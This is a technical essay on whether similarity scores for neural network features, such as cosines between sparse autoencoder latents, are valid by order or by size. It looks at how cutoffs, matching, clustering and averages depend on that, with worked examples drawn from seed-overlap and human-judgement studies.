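# Ordinal and cardinal validity of similarity metrics for neural features

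## Similarity scores and the two kinds of validity

Interpretability researchers mostly study neural networks one feature at a time. A feature is a unit of the network's internal activity that is studied on its own. It can be a single neuron, a direction in the space of a layer's activations, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list is a latent, and its encoder direction determines when it is active. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's fixed decoder direction and adds up the results to reconstruct the vector. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) instead reserves "feature" for the property of the model that a latent may or may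 not capture. A representation is the activations of a whole layer over a set of inputs, which *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher et al., 2023) writes as a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each neuron.

A similarity score is the number a metric assigns to a pair of features or representations. "Metric" is a loose term here, since cosine similarity, for example, does not satisfy the axioms of a mathematical distance.

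People need such scores because latents come in no particular order. If an SAE's latents are shuffled the same way in the encoder and decoder, the weights look quite different but the SAE computes the same function. To find out whether two training runs found the same features, researchers therefore have to pair up the latents first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only the random seed changed. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both cosines were at least 0.7. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the small language model Pythia 160M, 42%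 of latents passed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

Researchers also score pairs of features within one model to find duplicates, and pairs across models to see which concepts two architectures have in common. Psychologists were doing something similar decades earlier. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes multidimensional scaling, which turns people's judgements of how alike stimuli are into a map where similar stimuli are close together.

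The 30% figure depends on two claims. The first is that each latent's best match is correctly identified, which depends on the order of the scores. The second is that 0.7 marks the point at which two latents amount to one feature, which depends on the size of the scores. Evidence for either claim does little to support the other. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the encoder and decoder pairings can match a latent to the same counterpart while both cosines stay moderate. Agreement on which latents match is therefore a weaker result than a close match.

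### Four families of score

Write $h_j(x)$ for the activation of latent $j$ on input $x$, never negative, and $d_j$ for its decoder direction. The cheapest score is the cosine between two decoder directions:

$$s_{\text{dec}}(j,k)=\frac{\langle d_j,d_k\rangle}{\|d_j\|\,\|d_k\|}$$

Decoder cosine similarity can be computed from weights alone, but both SAEs must read from the same place in the same model, or their directions will be in different spaces. The encoder version has the same form. The 0.7 cutoff is widely used in this family of metrics, though not always with the same procedure. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to decoder cosines alone and allows several latents to share the same match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) takes absolute values first, so that opposite directions count as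 alike, and keeps the stricter two-sided test as a separate statistic. The "shared" fractions in these papers are therefore different quantities.

Decoder geometry also doesn't show when a latent fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn exactly the right decoder direction while the matching encoder entry almost never ranks high enough to become active. The audit found a real but loose correlation of 0.657 between cosine similarity and a measure of how specific each latent's effect was under ablation (removal of the latent's contribution).

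Activation scores compare the occasions on which two latents fire. Suvorikova and colleagues use the uncentred cosine

$$\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}}$$

where the average runs over inputs. Pearson correlation is the same thing after subtracting each latent's mean, and for latents that fire on one token in thousands the subtraction changes little. Jaccard overlap throws away the strength of firing. If $A_j$ is the set of inputs on which latent $j$ is active, then

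$$J(j,k)=\frac{|A_j\cap A_k|}{|A_j\cup A_k|}$$

Suppose two latents each fire on 100 tokens, always at the same strength, and share 50 of those tokens. Their uncentred cosine $\rho$ is 0.5, and their Jaccard overlap $J$ is 50/150, or about 0.33. If all latents fire equally often and at constant strength, $J=\rho/(2-\rho)$, so the two scores rank all pairs in the same order but give a pair different values unless its latents share none or all of their tokens.

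To compare effects on the output, remove one latent's contribution and record what changes. With $F$ as the map from the activation $a(x)$ to the model's output, the change is $\Delta_j(x)=F(a(x)-h_j(x)d_j)-F(a(x))$. Its typical size is the root mean square over inputs, $N_j=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\|\Delta_j\|^2]}$, and the score is the cosine between changes, pooled over inputs:

$$s_{\text{eff}}(j,k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_j\cdot\Delta_k]}{N_j\,N_k}$$

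If everything downstream of the SAE were linear, with matrix $W$, removing latent $j$ would change the output by $-h_jWd_j$, and the score would be the product of $\rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)$ and the cosine between $Wd_j$ and $Wd_k$. The score's magnitude could therefore never exceed that of the activation score. Two latents that push the output the same way but never fire on the same input would score zero, which is a strange result if the score is meant to measure whether they do the same job.

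The remaining family compares what features seem to be about. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the inputs that activate a neuron most, crop them to the relevant part, embed each one with a foundation model such as CLIP (which places images and text in one space), and average the embeddings into a vector $v_j$. The score is $\cos(v_j,v_k)$. On ImageNet, the average stabilized with about 30 examples per neuron. The text version uses the same formula, but $v_j$ is the embedding of a written description of the feature. Both versions work across models because the two features don't need to be in the same space, but both scores depend on which inputs or descriptions the embedding model places close together.

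These families can give opposite results. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have decoder similarity 1 and activation similarity 0, or the reverse, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. A separate set of scores compares whole representations by mapping two activation matrices to one number.

### What the numbers could mean

The vocabulary for this comes from psychology. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which transformations of the numbers preserve the information in them. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any increasing transformation. An interval scale, such as Celsius, allows only $x'=ax+b$ with positive $a$, so differences are comparable, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, and only its unit is arbitrary. His other type,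 the nominal scale, uses numbers as labels. Stevens later added the absolute scale, for ratio scales with a natural unit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. It allows only the identity transformation. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, give counting as the example. Counting seven people in a room involves no choice of unit or zero.

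Stevens argued for using only statistics that stay the same when one legitimate set of numbers replaces another, a principle that *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) sets out. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using his typology of scales to guide the design of statistical software. Stevens himself conceded that "illegal" averages of ordinal data often lead to useful results. For similarity scores, the ban on statistics matters less than the test he proposed at the end of his paper, which is whether the scale still serves its purpose if you square or cube the values. Squaring a set of non-negative cosines leaves every nearest neighbour unchanged, but a cutoff of 0.7 then admits only pairs that used to score at least about 0.84.

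As a fact about two vectors a cosine is perfectly exact. Scale type becomes an issue once somebody uses the cosine to stand for something else, and that something is the reference similarity: human judgement of how alike two features are, say, or the likeness of their effects on the output. Call the score $s$ and the reference $r$, and suppose for now that the score determines the reference exactly:

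$$r=g(s)$$

The function $g$ is the link function. A score has ordinal validity if $g$ is increasing, so that a higher score always goes with a higher reference similarity. It has interval validity if $g$ is a straight line with positive slope, $g(s)=a+bs$, so that equal steps in score are equal steps in the reference. It has absolute validity if $g(s)=s$. Interval and absolute validity are both forms of cardinal validity, in which the sizes of scores carry information. (A ratio version, $g(s)=bs$, sits between them.)

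The link function is explicit in a case from Suvorikova and colleagues. Suppose one SAE has a single latent and another SAE splits it into pieces, which fire on separate inputs but at the original strength and in the original direction. Our reference is the share of the original's energy (its mean squared activation) that a piece carries. In this idealised model, the activation score between the original and a piece is the square root of that share, so $g(s)=s^2$. A score of 0.5 means a quarter of the original's energy, and a score of 0.71 means half. The score ranks the pieces perfectly, but reading 0.71 as "71% the same" overstates the share, and a cutoff of 0.7 would pass a latent that carries only half of the original's energy.

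Real scores never determine the reference exactly. With noise the link function describes the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid s]=g(s)$$

The three definitions carry over, but individual pairs can now lie above or below the curve, and two pairs with close scores can come out in the wrong order even when $g$ is increasing. Sometimes the reference is only a set of comparisons, because people can say which of two things is more like a third but not by how much. In that case, averages of $r$ mean little. *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* (2019) models the probability that a judge calls $j$ farther than $k$ from $i$ as $F(D_{ij}-D_{ik})$, where $D$ is squared distance and $F$ is an S-shaped curve that passes through one half at zero. Judges therefore choose at random when the distances are equal and almost always choose the same answer when the gap is large. Since the rate at which judges disagree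 depends on the gap, noisy comparisons contain some information about its size.

Without noise, a score with absolute validity also has interval validity, and a score with interval validity also has ordinal validity. In practice, validity is only approximate, and approximate validity of one kind does not imply approximate validity of the next. If each value of a score is slightly off, pairs of features whose true similarities differ by less than the errors can swap ranks.

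### Anchored and global order

Anchored order, the weaker kind, compares pairs that share a feature, such as whether A is nearer to B than to C. Global order, the stronger kind, compares any two pairs, such as whether A and B are more alike than C and D. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) draws the same distinction between triple and quadruple comparisons, for points in space whose distances are observed only after an unknown increasing function has been applied to them.

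Correct global order guarantees correct anchored order, but a metric can easily have correct anchored order without correct global order. Suppose A and B have reference similarity 0.9, C and D have 0.8, and every other pairing of the four is far lower. A metric that gives 0.7 to A and B and 0.85 to C and D, and keeps the other pairs low and in the correct order, ranks each feature's partners correctly but wrongly scores C and D as more similar than A and B.

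Arias-Castro shows that if the points fill out a connected region of Euclidean space more and more densely, anchored comparisons determine the whole arrangement in the limit, up to rotation, reflection, shift and overall scale. With enough comparisons, then, order gives you relative distances. It would be unwise to rely on this for neural features, because the theory holds the dimension fixed and implicitly small, whereas SAE directions commonly have hundreds of coordinates. The theory also assumes that the true distances are Euclidean. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) gives an example where that assumption is a problem. People reliably report that red is more like blue than it is like bird, but a Euclidean map of the words also implies a ratio of distances, such as bird being ten times as far from red as blue is, which nobody judged.

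### Five pairs and two metrics

Take five pairs of features with known reference similarities, and two metrics that score them.

| Pair | Reference | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Spearman correlation with reference | | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.382 | 0.06 |

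Spearman correlation compares ranks, so A's perfect 1.0 means that it puts all five pairs in the right order. (Stevens listed rank correlation under interval scales because it treats the steps between successive ranks as equal, but no increasing transformation of the scores changes its value.) A's values themselves are far off. For example, it gives 0.81 to a pair whose reference similarity is 0.1. B's values are all close to the reference, but it scores pair 4 slightly too high and pair 5 too low. These errors total 0.22, just enough to reverse the order of the two pairs, whose true similarities differ by 0.2.

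At the customary cutoff of 0.7, all five pairs pass under A, including one with almost nothing in common. Under B, only pairs 4 and 5 pass, as they should. However, A correctly ranks the most similar pair first, while B wrongly gives pair 4 the highest score. Which kind of validity is better therefore depends on the task. B is the better choice for merging duplicates at a fixed cutoff, and A for finding the single best match.

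Pearson correlation does not help in choosing between the metrics, since it is 0.97 for both. Some of A's error is also easy to correct. Fitting a least-squares line from A's scores to the reference values reduces its mean absolute error from 0.382 to about 0.06, the same level as B's, but this requires reference values, and here the same five pairs are used for both fitting and evaluation. Raising the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.9 would also have selected the correct two pairs under A. B's ranking error cannot be corrected by rescaling, because no increasing function of its scores will rank pair 5 above pair 4. How much this matters depends on whether the two pairs are ever compared. If they share no feature, the error affects only the global ranking, not a search for each feature's nearest counterpart.

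## Which decisions depend only on the order of scores

Metric A in the example above had a perfect ranking but badly wrong values. Whether that matters depends on what you do with the scores. You can check with a version of Stevens's squaring test, in which you replace every score with an increasing function of itself, such as its square or square root, and rerun the procedure with all other settings unchanged. Squaring bunches low scores and spreads high ones, the square root does roughly the reverse, and neither changes which of two scores is higher. If the result changes, the procedure depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

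Squaring preserves order only for scores of zero or more. A cosine of −0.5 becomes 0.25 and ranks above 0.4, which becomes 0.16, so for scores that can be negative it is better to use $s|s|$, which keeps the sign. An unchanged result is weaker evidence than a changed one, because it covers only the scores and functions you tried. To be certain that a procedure never uses the sizes of scores, you have to check that its steps only compare them, and even then the order itself may be wrong.

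### Lookups, lists, clusters and cutoffs

Nearest-neighbour lookup, which finds the feature most similar to a given one, needs only anchored order, the order of scores within each feature's list. It never compares one feature's list with another's, so its results stay the same even if a different increasing function is applied to each list. A list of the 20 most similar pairs, such as one that somebody checks by hand for duplicates, needs global order, the order of scores across all pairs. The pairs on it stay the same if one increasing function is applied to every score, but can change if the function differs between features. For example, doubling all of feature A's scores leaves A's nearest neighbour the same but moves A's pairs up the list.

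The linkage rule determines whether hierarchical clustering depends only on the order of scores. Single linkage repeatedly merges the two clusters whose most similar members have the highest score. It compares only individual scores, so applying an increasing function to them leaves the order of merges unchanged. Average linkage compares mean scores between clusters, and an increasing function can change which mean is higher. Suppose A and B score 0.95 and have already merged. C scores 0.9 with A and 0.1 with B, D scores 0.55 with both, and C and D score 0.2 with each other. Under average linkage, D joins first because its mean of 0.55 is higher than C's mean of 0.5. Squaring the scores changes C's mean to 0.41 and D's to about 0.30, so C joins first. Under single linkage, C joins first both before and after squaring.

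A percentile cutoff, such as "the top 1% of pairs", selects the same pairs after any rescaling that preserves the order of scores. A fixed cutoff, such as 0.7, can select different pairs, so it fails the audit, but it doesn't require full cardinal validity. The scores only have to be in the correct order around the cutoff, and we have to know which reference similarity a score of 0.7 corresponds to. The shape of the link function elsewhere doesn't affect which pairs pass.

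Comparisons between averages also depend on more than the order of scores. Mean maximum cosine similarity, which *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) credits to Sharkey and colleagues, takes each latent's highest cosine with any latent in another dictionary and averages these maxima. Applying an increasing function to the cosines never changes which latent gives the maximum, but it can change which of two averages is higher. For example, maxima of 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.6, which is less than the average of two maxima of 0.65. If the maxima are squared, the first average becomes 0.45 and the second becomes 0.42, so the first is now higher.

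### One-to-one matching

The Hungarian algorithm looks as if it should depend only on order, since all it returns is a list of pairs. It doesn't, because it chooses the pairing with the highest total. Let the rows below be two latents from one SAE and the columns two latents from another:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.6\\0.6&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal pairing totals 1.1 and the off-diagonal pairing totals 1.2, so the off-diagonal pairing wins. After squaring, the diagonal totals 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85 and the off-diagonal totals 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, so the diagonal wins. The order of the entries never changed. (Square roots leave the off-diagonal ahead, by about 1.55 to 1.40, so an audit with the square root alone would have missed the problem.)

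This can change the number of "shared" features, even if you apply the cutoff to the original cosines. With a cutoff of 0.7, half of the latents count as shared under the diagonal pairing, which has one pair at 0.9. None count as shared under the off-diagonal pairing, because both of its pairs are at 0.6.

The conflict arises because both rows have the first column as their nearest neighbour. When every latent has a different nearest neighbour, pairing each latent with its own gives the highest possible total under any increasing function, so the Hungarian algorithm finds that pairing. The sizes of the scores therefore affect the matching only when latents share a nearest neighbour. This seems to be uncommon between SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Paulo and Belrose found that the vast majority of latents had the same cosine with their Hungarian match as with their nearest neighbour,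 and that the share of shared latents barely changed when they used nearest neighbours instead. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a Jaccard overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents that the two methods matched. The methods may not agree as closely for SAEs of very different sizes, because several latents in the larger SAE can be fragments of one latent in the smaller and so share a nearest neighbour.

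A greedy procedure avoids the problem by repeatedly matching the highest-scoring pair among the remaining features. In the example, it picks the diagonal under any increasing function of the scores. It also needs only anchored order because, if there are no ties, it always produces the one pairing in which no two features score higher with each other than each does with its own partner. However, it leaves some features very poorly matched, such as the pair that scores 0.2 in the example.

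The Hungarian algorithm doesn't need exact values either. Replacing each score $s$ with $0.3+0.5s$ changes the totals to 1.15 and 1.2, and the same pairing still wins. Every complete pairing has the same number of pairs, so a linear transformation with positive slope preserves the order of the totals. Interval validity is therefore enough, as it is for average linkage and for comparing mean maximum cosines. A fixed cutoff fails this second audit because a score of 0.7 becomes 0.65.

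### How many features two training runs share

Paulo and Belrose reported shares of 30% for Llama 3 8B and 42% for the smaller SAEs on Pythia 160M, using Hungarian matching with a fixed cutoff of 0.7. By the audit's criteria, this method makes the shares highly sensitive to changes in the scores' values, even when their order stays the same. The distribution of matched cosines reduces this sensitivity because it has two peaks. The high peak consists of latents with a close counterpart in the other SAE, and the low peak consists of latents that the algorithm had to pair with something largely unrelated.

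A gap between humps in the score distribution makes the choice of cutoff less arbitrary, because few pairs change sides when the cutoff moves within the gap. Suppose that, of 1,000 matched pairs, 400 score around 0.9, 580 score around 0.3, and the other 20 are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85. With a cutoff of 0.7, squaring the scores has the same effect as raising the cutoff to 0.84, and taking square roots has the same effect as lowering it to 0.49. The share of pairs that pass stays between 40% and 42%. If the 1,000 scores were instead spread evenly from 0 to 1, 16% would pass after squaring and 51% after taking square roots.

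The humps in a histogram of scores depend on the scale, since an increasing function can flatten one hump or create another. But if no pairs score between 0.5 and 0.8, none will fall between the transformed values of 0.5 and 0.8 either. Counting the pairs in the gap is therefore safer than judging by the shape of the histogram. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* relies on such a gap when it discards latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less. The exact threshold makes little difference because the distribution of these cosines has two well-separated humps.

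The gap is probably less clear in the seed study. In a blog post on related work, EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, explains that the 0.7 cutoff excludes over 99% of latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. Those latents had an average cosine of 0.33, against 0.72 for latents whose matchings agree. Since the second average is so close to the cutoff, either many agreeing pairs score near 0.7 or a good number fall well below it. So the cutoff seems strict, and a lower one could give a noticeably higher share. The post also reports 53% where the paper reports 42%, for the same layer, model and SAE size and a very similar definition, so it is best to treat such figures as rough.

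Paulo and Belrose plot the share of matched latents against the cutoff, so readers can judge how sensitive the share is to that choice. A simpler alternative is to report the share at several cutoffs, as *PhysSAE* (2026) does with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for SAEs trained on networks that solve differential equations.

Gerasimov and colleagues provide better evidence that the split is real. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest latent values on each input, on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to it. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few were in between. If most latents had best matches with cosines near 0.7, they would pass the threshold in some runs and fail in others, so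 many would fall in between.

The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to cosines. Recurring latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and the others on 0.18%. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many non-recurring latents as recurring ones, and this still damaged the reconstruction much less. However, they compared latents that recur in at least 95% of runs with latents that recur in at most 5%, so the result gives little evidence about exactly where to divide the two groups. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* also leaves out intermediate cases, which are latents that find a match in some of the other runs but not all.

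Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share a smaller fraction of their latents across seeds, with everything else held fixed. The overlap also fell when they let more latents be active at once, and rose with longer training. The effect of size doesn't seem to be an artefact of the 0.7 cutoff. A larger SAE has more candidates for each match, which should raise the best cosine that arises by chance and so, if anything, increase the overlap. EleutherAI also found that at 131,000 latents, the encoder and decoder matchings still disagreed for more than 30% of latents, regardless of their cosines.

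A share of matched features means little without the training budget. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) finds that, with a cutoff of 0.9 on absolute decoder cosines, the overlap between seeds rises with training. It reached 19.8% after about 200 million activations for SAEs with 16,384 latents, and 30.7% after half as many activations for SAEs with 2,048 latents.

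A gap in the scores can show where to cut, but not what the pairs above the cutoff are good for. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent from one layer of an image model, separately removed its match from another seed's SAE, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. To predict which pairs would pass, Li used pairs from a separate setting to choose cutoffs of 0.71 for the encoder cosine and 0.96 for the decoder cosine. The resulting rule was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in each of the three test settings.

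The algebra shows why 0.7 would be far too low for the decoder. At the layer where the removal happens, the same relative error is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the uncentred cosine between the two latents' activations, and $r$ is the overall strength of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. Suppose the two latents fire in perfect proportion, so $\rho=1$. The error is then smallest when $r=c$, where it equals $1-c^2$. With a decoder cosine of 0.7 that is 0.51, about twice what Li allows, and no pair with a decoder cosine below about 0.87 can meet the standard at that layer. A latent can therefore count as "shared" in the seed studies and still be a poor substitute for its match.

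### What an average over matches assumes

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, dispense with the cutoff. Their Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC) finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total absolute cosine and reports the mean over all matched pairs:

$$\text{PW-MCC}=\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\cos(d_i,d'_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

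Here $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder directions of the two SAEs, each with $n$ latents, and $\pi$ ranges over the one-to-one matchings. The PW-MCC was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M. This can't be compared directly with the 42%, because the two figures measure different things and come from SAEs that differ in size, layer and training data. Song and colleagues also picked the hyperparameters that gave the highest PW-MCC.

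Averaging cosine similarities assumes interval validity, meaning that equal differences in cosine are equally important. A rise from 0.2 to 0.3 in one pair exactly offsets a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 in another, even though the first pair was unrelated before the rise and is still nearly unrelated after it. The average also gives every latent the same weight, however rarely it fires.

When the distribution of scores has two humps, the average may also be far from nearly all the latents' scores. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could come from an SAE where every pair scores 0.80, or from one where three quarters of the pairs score 0.95 and the rest 0.35. At a cutoff of 0.7, the first SAE shares all of its latents and the second shares 75%. If the matching stays the same, squaring the scores in the audit puts the second SAE ahead, at about 0.71 to 0.64, while taking square roots puts the first ahead, at 0.89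 to 0.88.

Song and colleagues note that the aggregate can hide instability among rare features, and they break it down by how often latents fire. In one pair of TopK runs, the mean cosine rose from 0.514 for the 127 rarest latents to 0.964 for the 33 most frequent. They also had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' written explanations from 1 to 10. The ratings rose steadily from 1.71 in the lowest range of cosines to 8.28 in the highest, which supports the order of the scores. It is harder to tell whether equal steps in cosine correspond to equal steps in explanation similarity, because there are five ranges with 20 sampled pairs in each, and the rating scale may not have equal steps either.

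A given PW-MCC also does not correspond to a fixed level of success at finding the true features. In synthetic data with a known dictionary, the score between two runs usually followed the score against the true features. But when the SAE had twice as many latents as there were true features, it scored 0.95 against the true features, while two runs scored only 0.77 against each other. With spare capacity, each run can learn a different set of good matches.

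One can compare two SAE designs without interval validity by sorting each design's matched cosines and comparing them percentile by percentile. If one design's cosines are higher at every percentile, its average will be higher after any increasing function is applied, as long as the matching stays fixed. If the percentile curves cross, which design has the higher average can depend on the scale, and showing the curves is more informative than reporting two averages.

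### Percentile cutoffs and their price

Some scores have no gap in their distribution where a cutoff could go. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) wanted to count the latents that promote a coherent group of words. They used only the weights to work out which output tokens each latent promotes, then measured how similar the top tokens are in spelling, how similar their embeddings are, and how concentrated the latent's effect is on a few tokens. These metrics score single latents rather than pairs, but the problem of choosing a cutoff is the same. The distributions were smooth and mostly had a single peak, so Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the metric's median in one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, and used the same three cutoffs for all the other layers.

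This passes the audit because the cutoffs are percentiles of the scores, so applying the same increasing function to every score doesn't change which latents pass. It assumes that scores are comparable across layers, and applying a different increasing function to each layer could change the results. It also can't establish how many latents are coherent, since half of those in the calibration layer pass each metric by construction. For Gemma-2-9B, the average share that passed all three metrics was 50.5% with cutoffs at the 25th percentile, 25.6% at the median and 10.0% at the 75th.

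The ranking of layers by pass rate changed much less. In all three models, the layers' pass rates across the same range of percentiles had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.953 with their pass rates at the median. So the finding that coherent latents are more common in some layers than others is fairly secure, but the claim that a quarter of latents are coherent is not. A language model that judged the tokens agreed closely with the classification (Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, averaged 0.83). However, Liu and Deng only showed it latents that passed all three cutoffs or failed all three, so this agreement is not evidence that the median is the right cutoff.

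The seed studies could not have used a percentile cutoff to count recurring features, because the top 30% of matched pairs is 30% of them in any two runs, however different the features are. They needed a similarity cutoff that can be interpreted without reference to the other pairs' scores.

| Decision | What it needs from the scores |
|---|---|
| Find a feature's nearest neighbour | Anchored order |
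| Pair features greedily | Anchored order |
| List the $k$ most similar pairs | Global order |
| Merge clusters by single linkage | Global order |
| Keep the top 1% of pairs | Global order |
| Keep pairs above a fixed cutoff | Correct order around the cutoff, and the reference similarity it stands for (roughly, if few pairs score nearby) |
| Match features by highest total score | Interval validity, or anchored order if no two features share a nearest neighbour |
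| Merge clusters by average linkage | Interval validity |
| Compare SAEs by mean maximum cosine or PW-MCC | Interval validity, or global order if one SAE is ahead at every percentile and the matching is fixed |
| Read a score or an average as an amount of similarity | Absolute validity |

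## Choosing what the score should predict

To use a cutoff, you have to choose the reference similarity it stands for, and that choice can determine whether two features count as similar. Dreyer and colleagues describe an image classifier with one neuron for a zebra's stripes and another for a boarfish's stripes. People would call the two features alike, but a network that has to tell the animals apart may use them for opposite purposes. A score that ranks the pair near the top would then agree with human judgement but not with the features' effects on the output.

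A similarity metric is valid only relative to a reference, which is whatever its score should predict. Researchers mostly use human judgement, the effects of intervening on the network, or features they planted in synthetic data.

### Human judgement and its noise

The obvious way to collect human judgements of similarity is to ask people to rate how alike two things are. The ratings may be only ordinal, and one person can answer 60% where another answers 80% for the same degree of similarity.

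Odd-one-out choices avoid the scale. If someone picks A as the outlier among A, B and C, then B and C are more like each other than either is like A. One choice gives two comparisons, one anchored at B and one at C, but we can't tell from it whether A is more like B or C.

People also make mistakes and disagree with each other, which limits how well any score can agree with them. Let $R_r$ be the reliability of the reference, meaning the correlation you would expect between two independent rounds of collecting it, and $R_s$ the same for the score. If the errors are independent, Spearman's formula of 1904 gives

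$$\rho_{\text{measured}}=\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_s\,R_r}$$

A cosine between fixed weights has reliability $R_s=1$. If the ratings have reliability $R_r=0.64$, even a perfect score will correlate with them at only about 0.8, so a measured correlation of 0.74 is close to the maximum. We can estimate $R_r$ by splitting the raters at random into two groups and correlating the groups' average ratings. Each group is half the panel, so a correlation of $R$ between them implies a reliability of $2R/(1+R)$ for the whole panel.

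The same calculation works for any noisy quantity. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) ranked 2,000 latents by nonlocality, which measures how spread out the text influencing a latent's activation is. They compared the rankings across encyclopedia text, maths problems and code. In a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, the average correlation between corpora was only 0.404. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.761, estimated from split halves of each corpus, gives a corrected correlation of 0.531. In an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, noise had little effect (0.877 against a ceiling of 0.981). In describing their method, the authors mention no correction for the halves being smaller than the full sample. If they made none, the ceilings are somewhat too low and the corrected correlations too high.

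### SemanticLens

Dreyer and colleagues tested their semantic score, the cosine $\cos(v_j,v_k)$ between two neurons' average embeddings, against both ratings and odd-one-out choices. Their method, SemanticLens, also has a measure for single neurons, clarity, which is the average cosine between the embeddings of a neuron's own examples:

$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\cos(e_a,e_b)=\frac{n\,\|\bar u\|^2-1}{n-1}$$

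Here $e_1,\dots,e_n$ are the embeddings of the $n$ examples and $\bar u$ is their mean after scaling each to length 1. The second form avoids computing every pair. Clarity is 1 if all the embeddings point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.

A neuron with two sharp themes can have the same clarity as a neuron with one vague theme. If a neuron's 30 examples form two groups of 15, with embeddings that are identical within each group and perpendicular between them, its clarity is 14/29, or about 0.48. A neuron has the same clarity if every pair of its examples has a cosine of 0.48. SemanticLens therefore has a third measure, polysemanticity, which clusters the examples into two groups and subtracts the cosine between the groups' summed embeddings from 1. The neuron with two themes scores 1, and the vague one scores 0.07.

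For the user studies, Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task in the similarity study used two randomly chosen neurons. Participants saw one set of ten images for one neuron and two separate sets of ten for the other. They picked the odd set out, then rated their confidence and how similar the outlier was to the rest. The study had six experiments of 50 tasks each, on three ResNet image classifiers. The score for each task was the average cosine similarity between the outlier's embedding and the embeddings of the other two sets.

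In the clarity study, participants chose the clearer of two image sets and rated single sets on a five-point scale. In the polysemanticity study, participants counted the themes in a set. Dreyer and colleagues coded one theme as 0, two or more as 1, and "no common theme" as 0.5. The researchers chose the 0.5 themselves, since no participant judged a set without a common theme to be halfway between a set with one theme and a set with several.

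The reported Pearson correlations between the measures and people's judgements are above 0.74. At 0.74, a linear fit to the score accounts for about 55% of the variance in the judgements. Scores from newer CLIP models matched people's judgements better than scores from older ones. Averaging the embeddings before comparing them worked better than comparing individual examples, while replacing cosine with Euclidean distance made no significant difference.

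The agreement holds for a filtered group of participants. For similarity, Dreyer and colleagues kept 59 of 108 sets of results. They dropped sets with less than 55% of outliers correct (guessing gives 33%) and sets where confidence didn't fall as rated similarity rose (a correlation above 0.15). Excluding people who click at random makes sense, but the second rule also selects for ratings that fit the expected pattern. The clarity and polysemanticity studies filtered only on a control question and kept 74 of 90 and 85 of 108, respectively.

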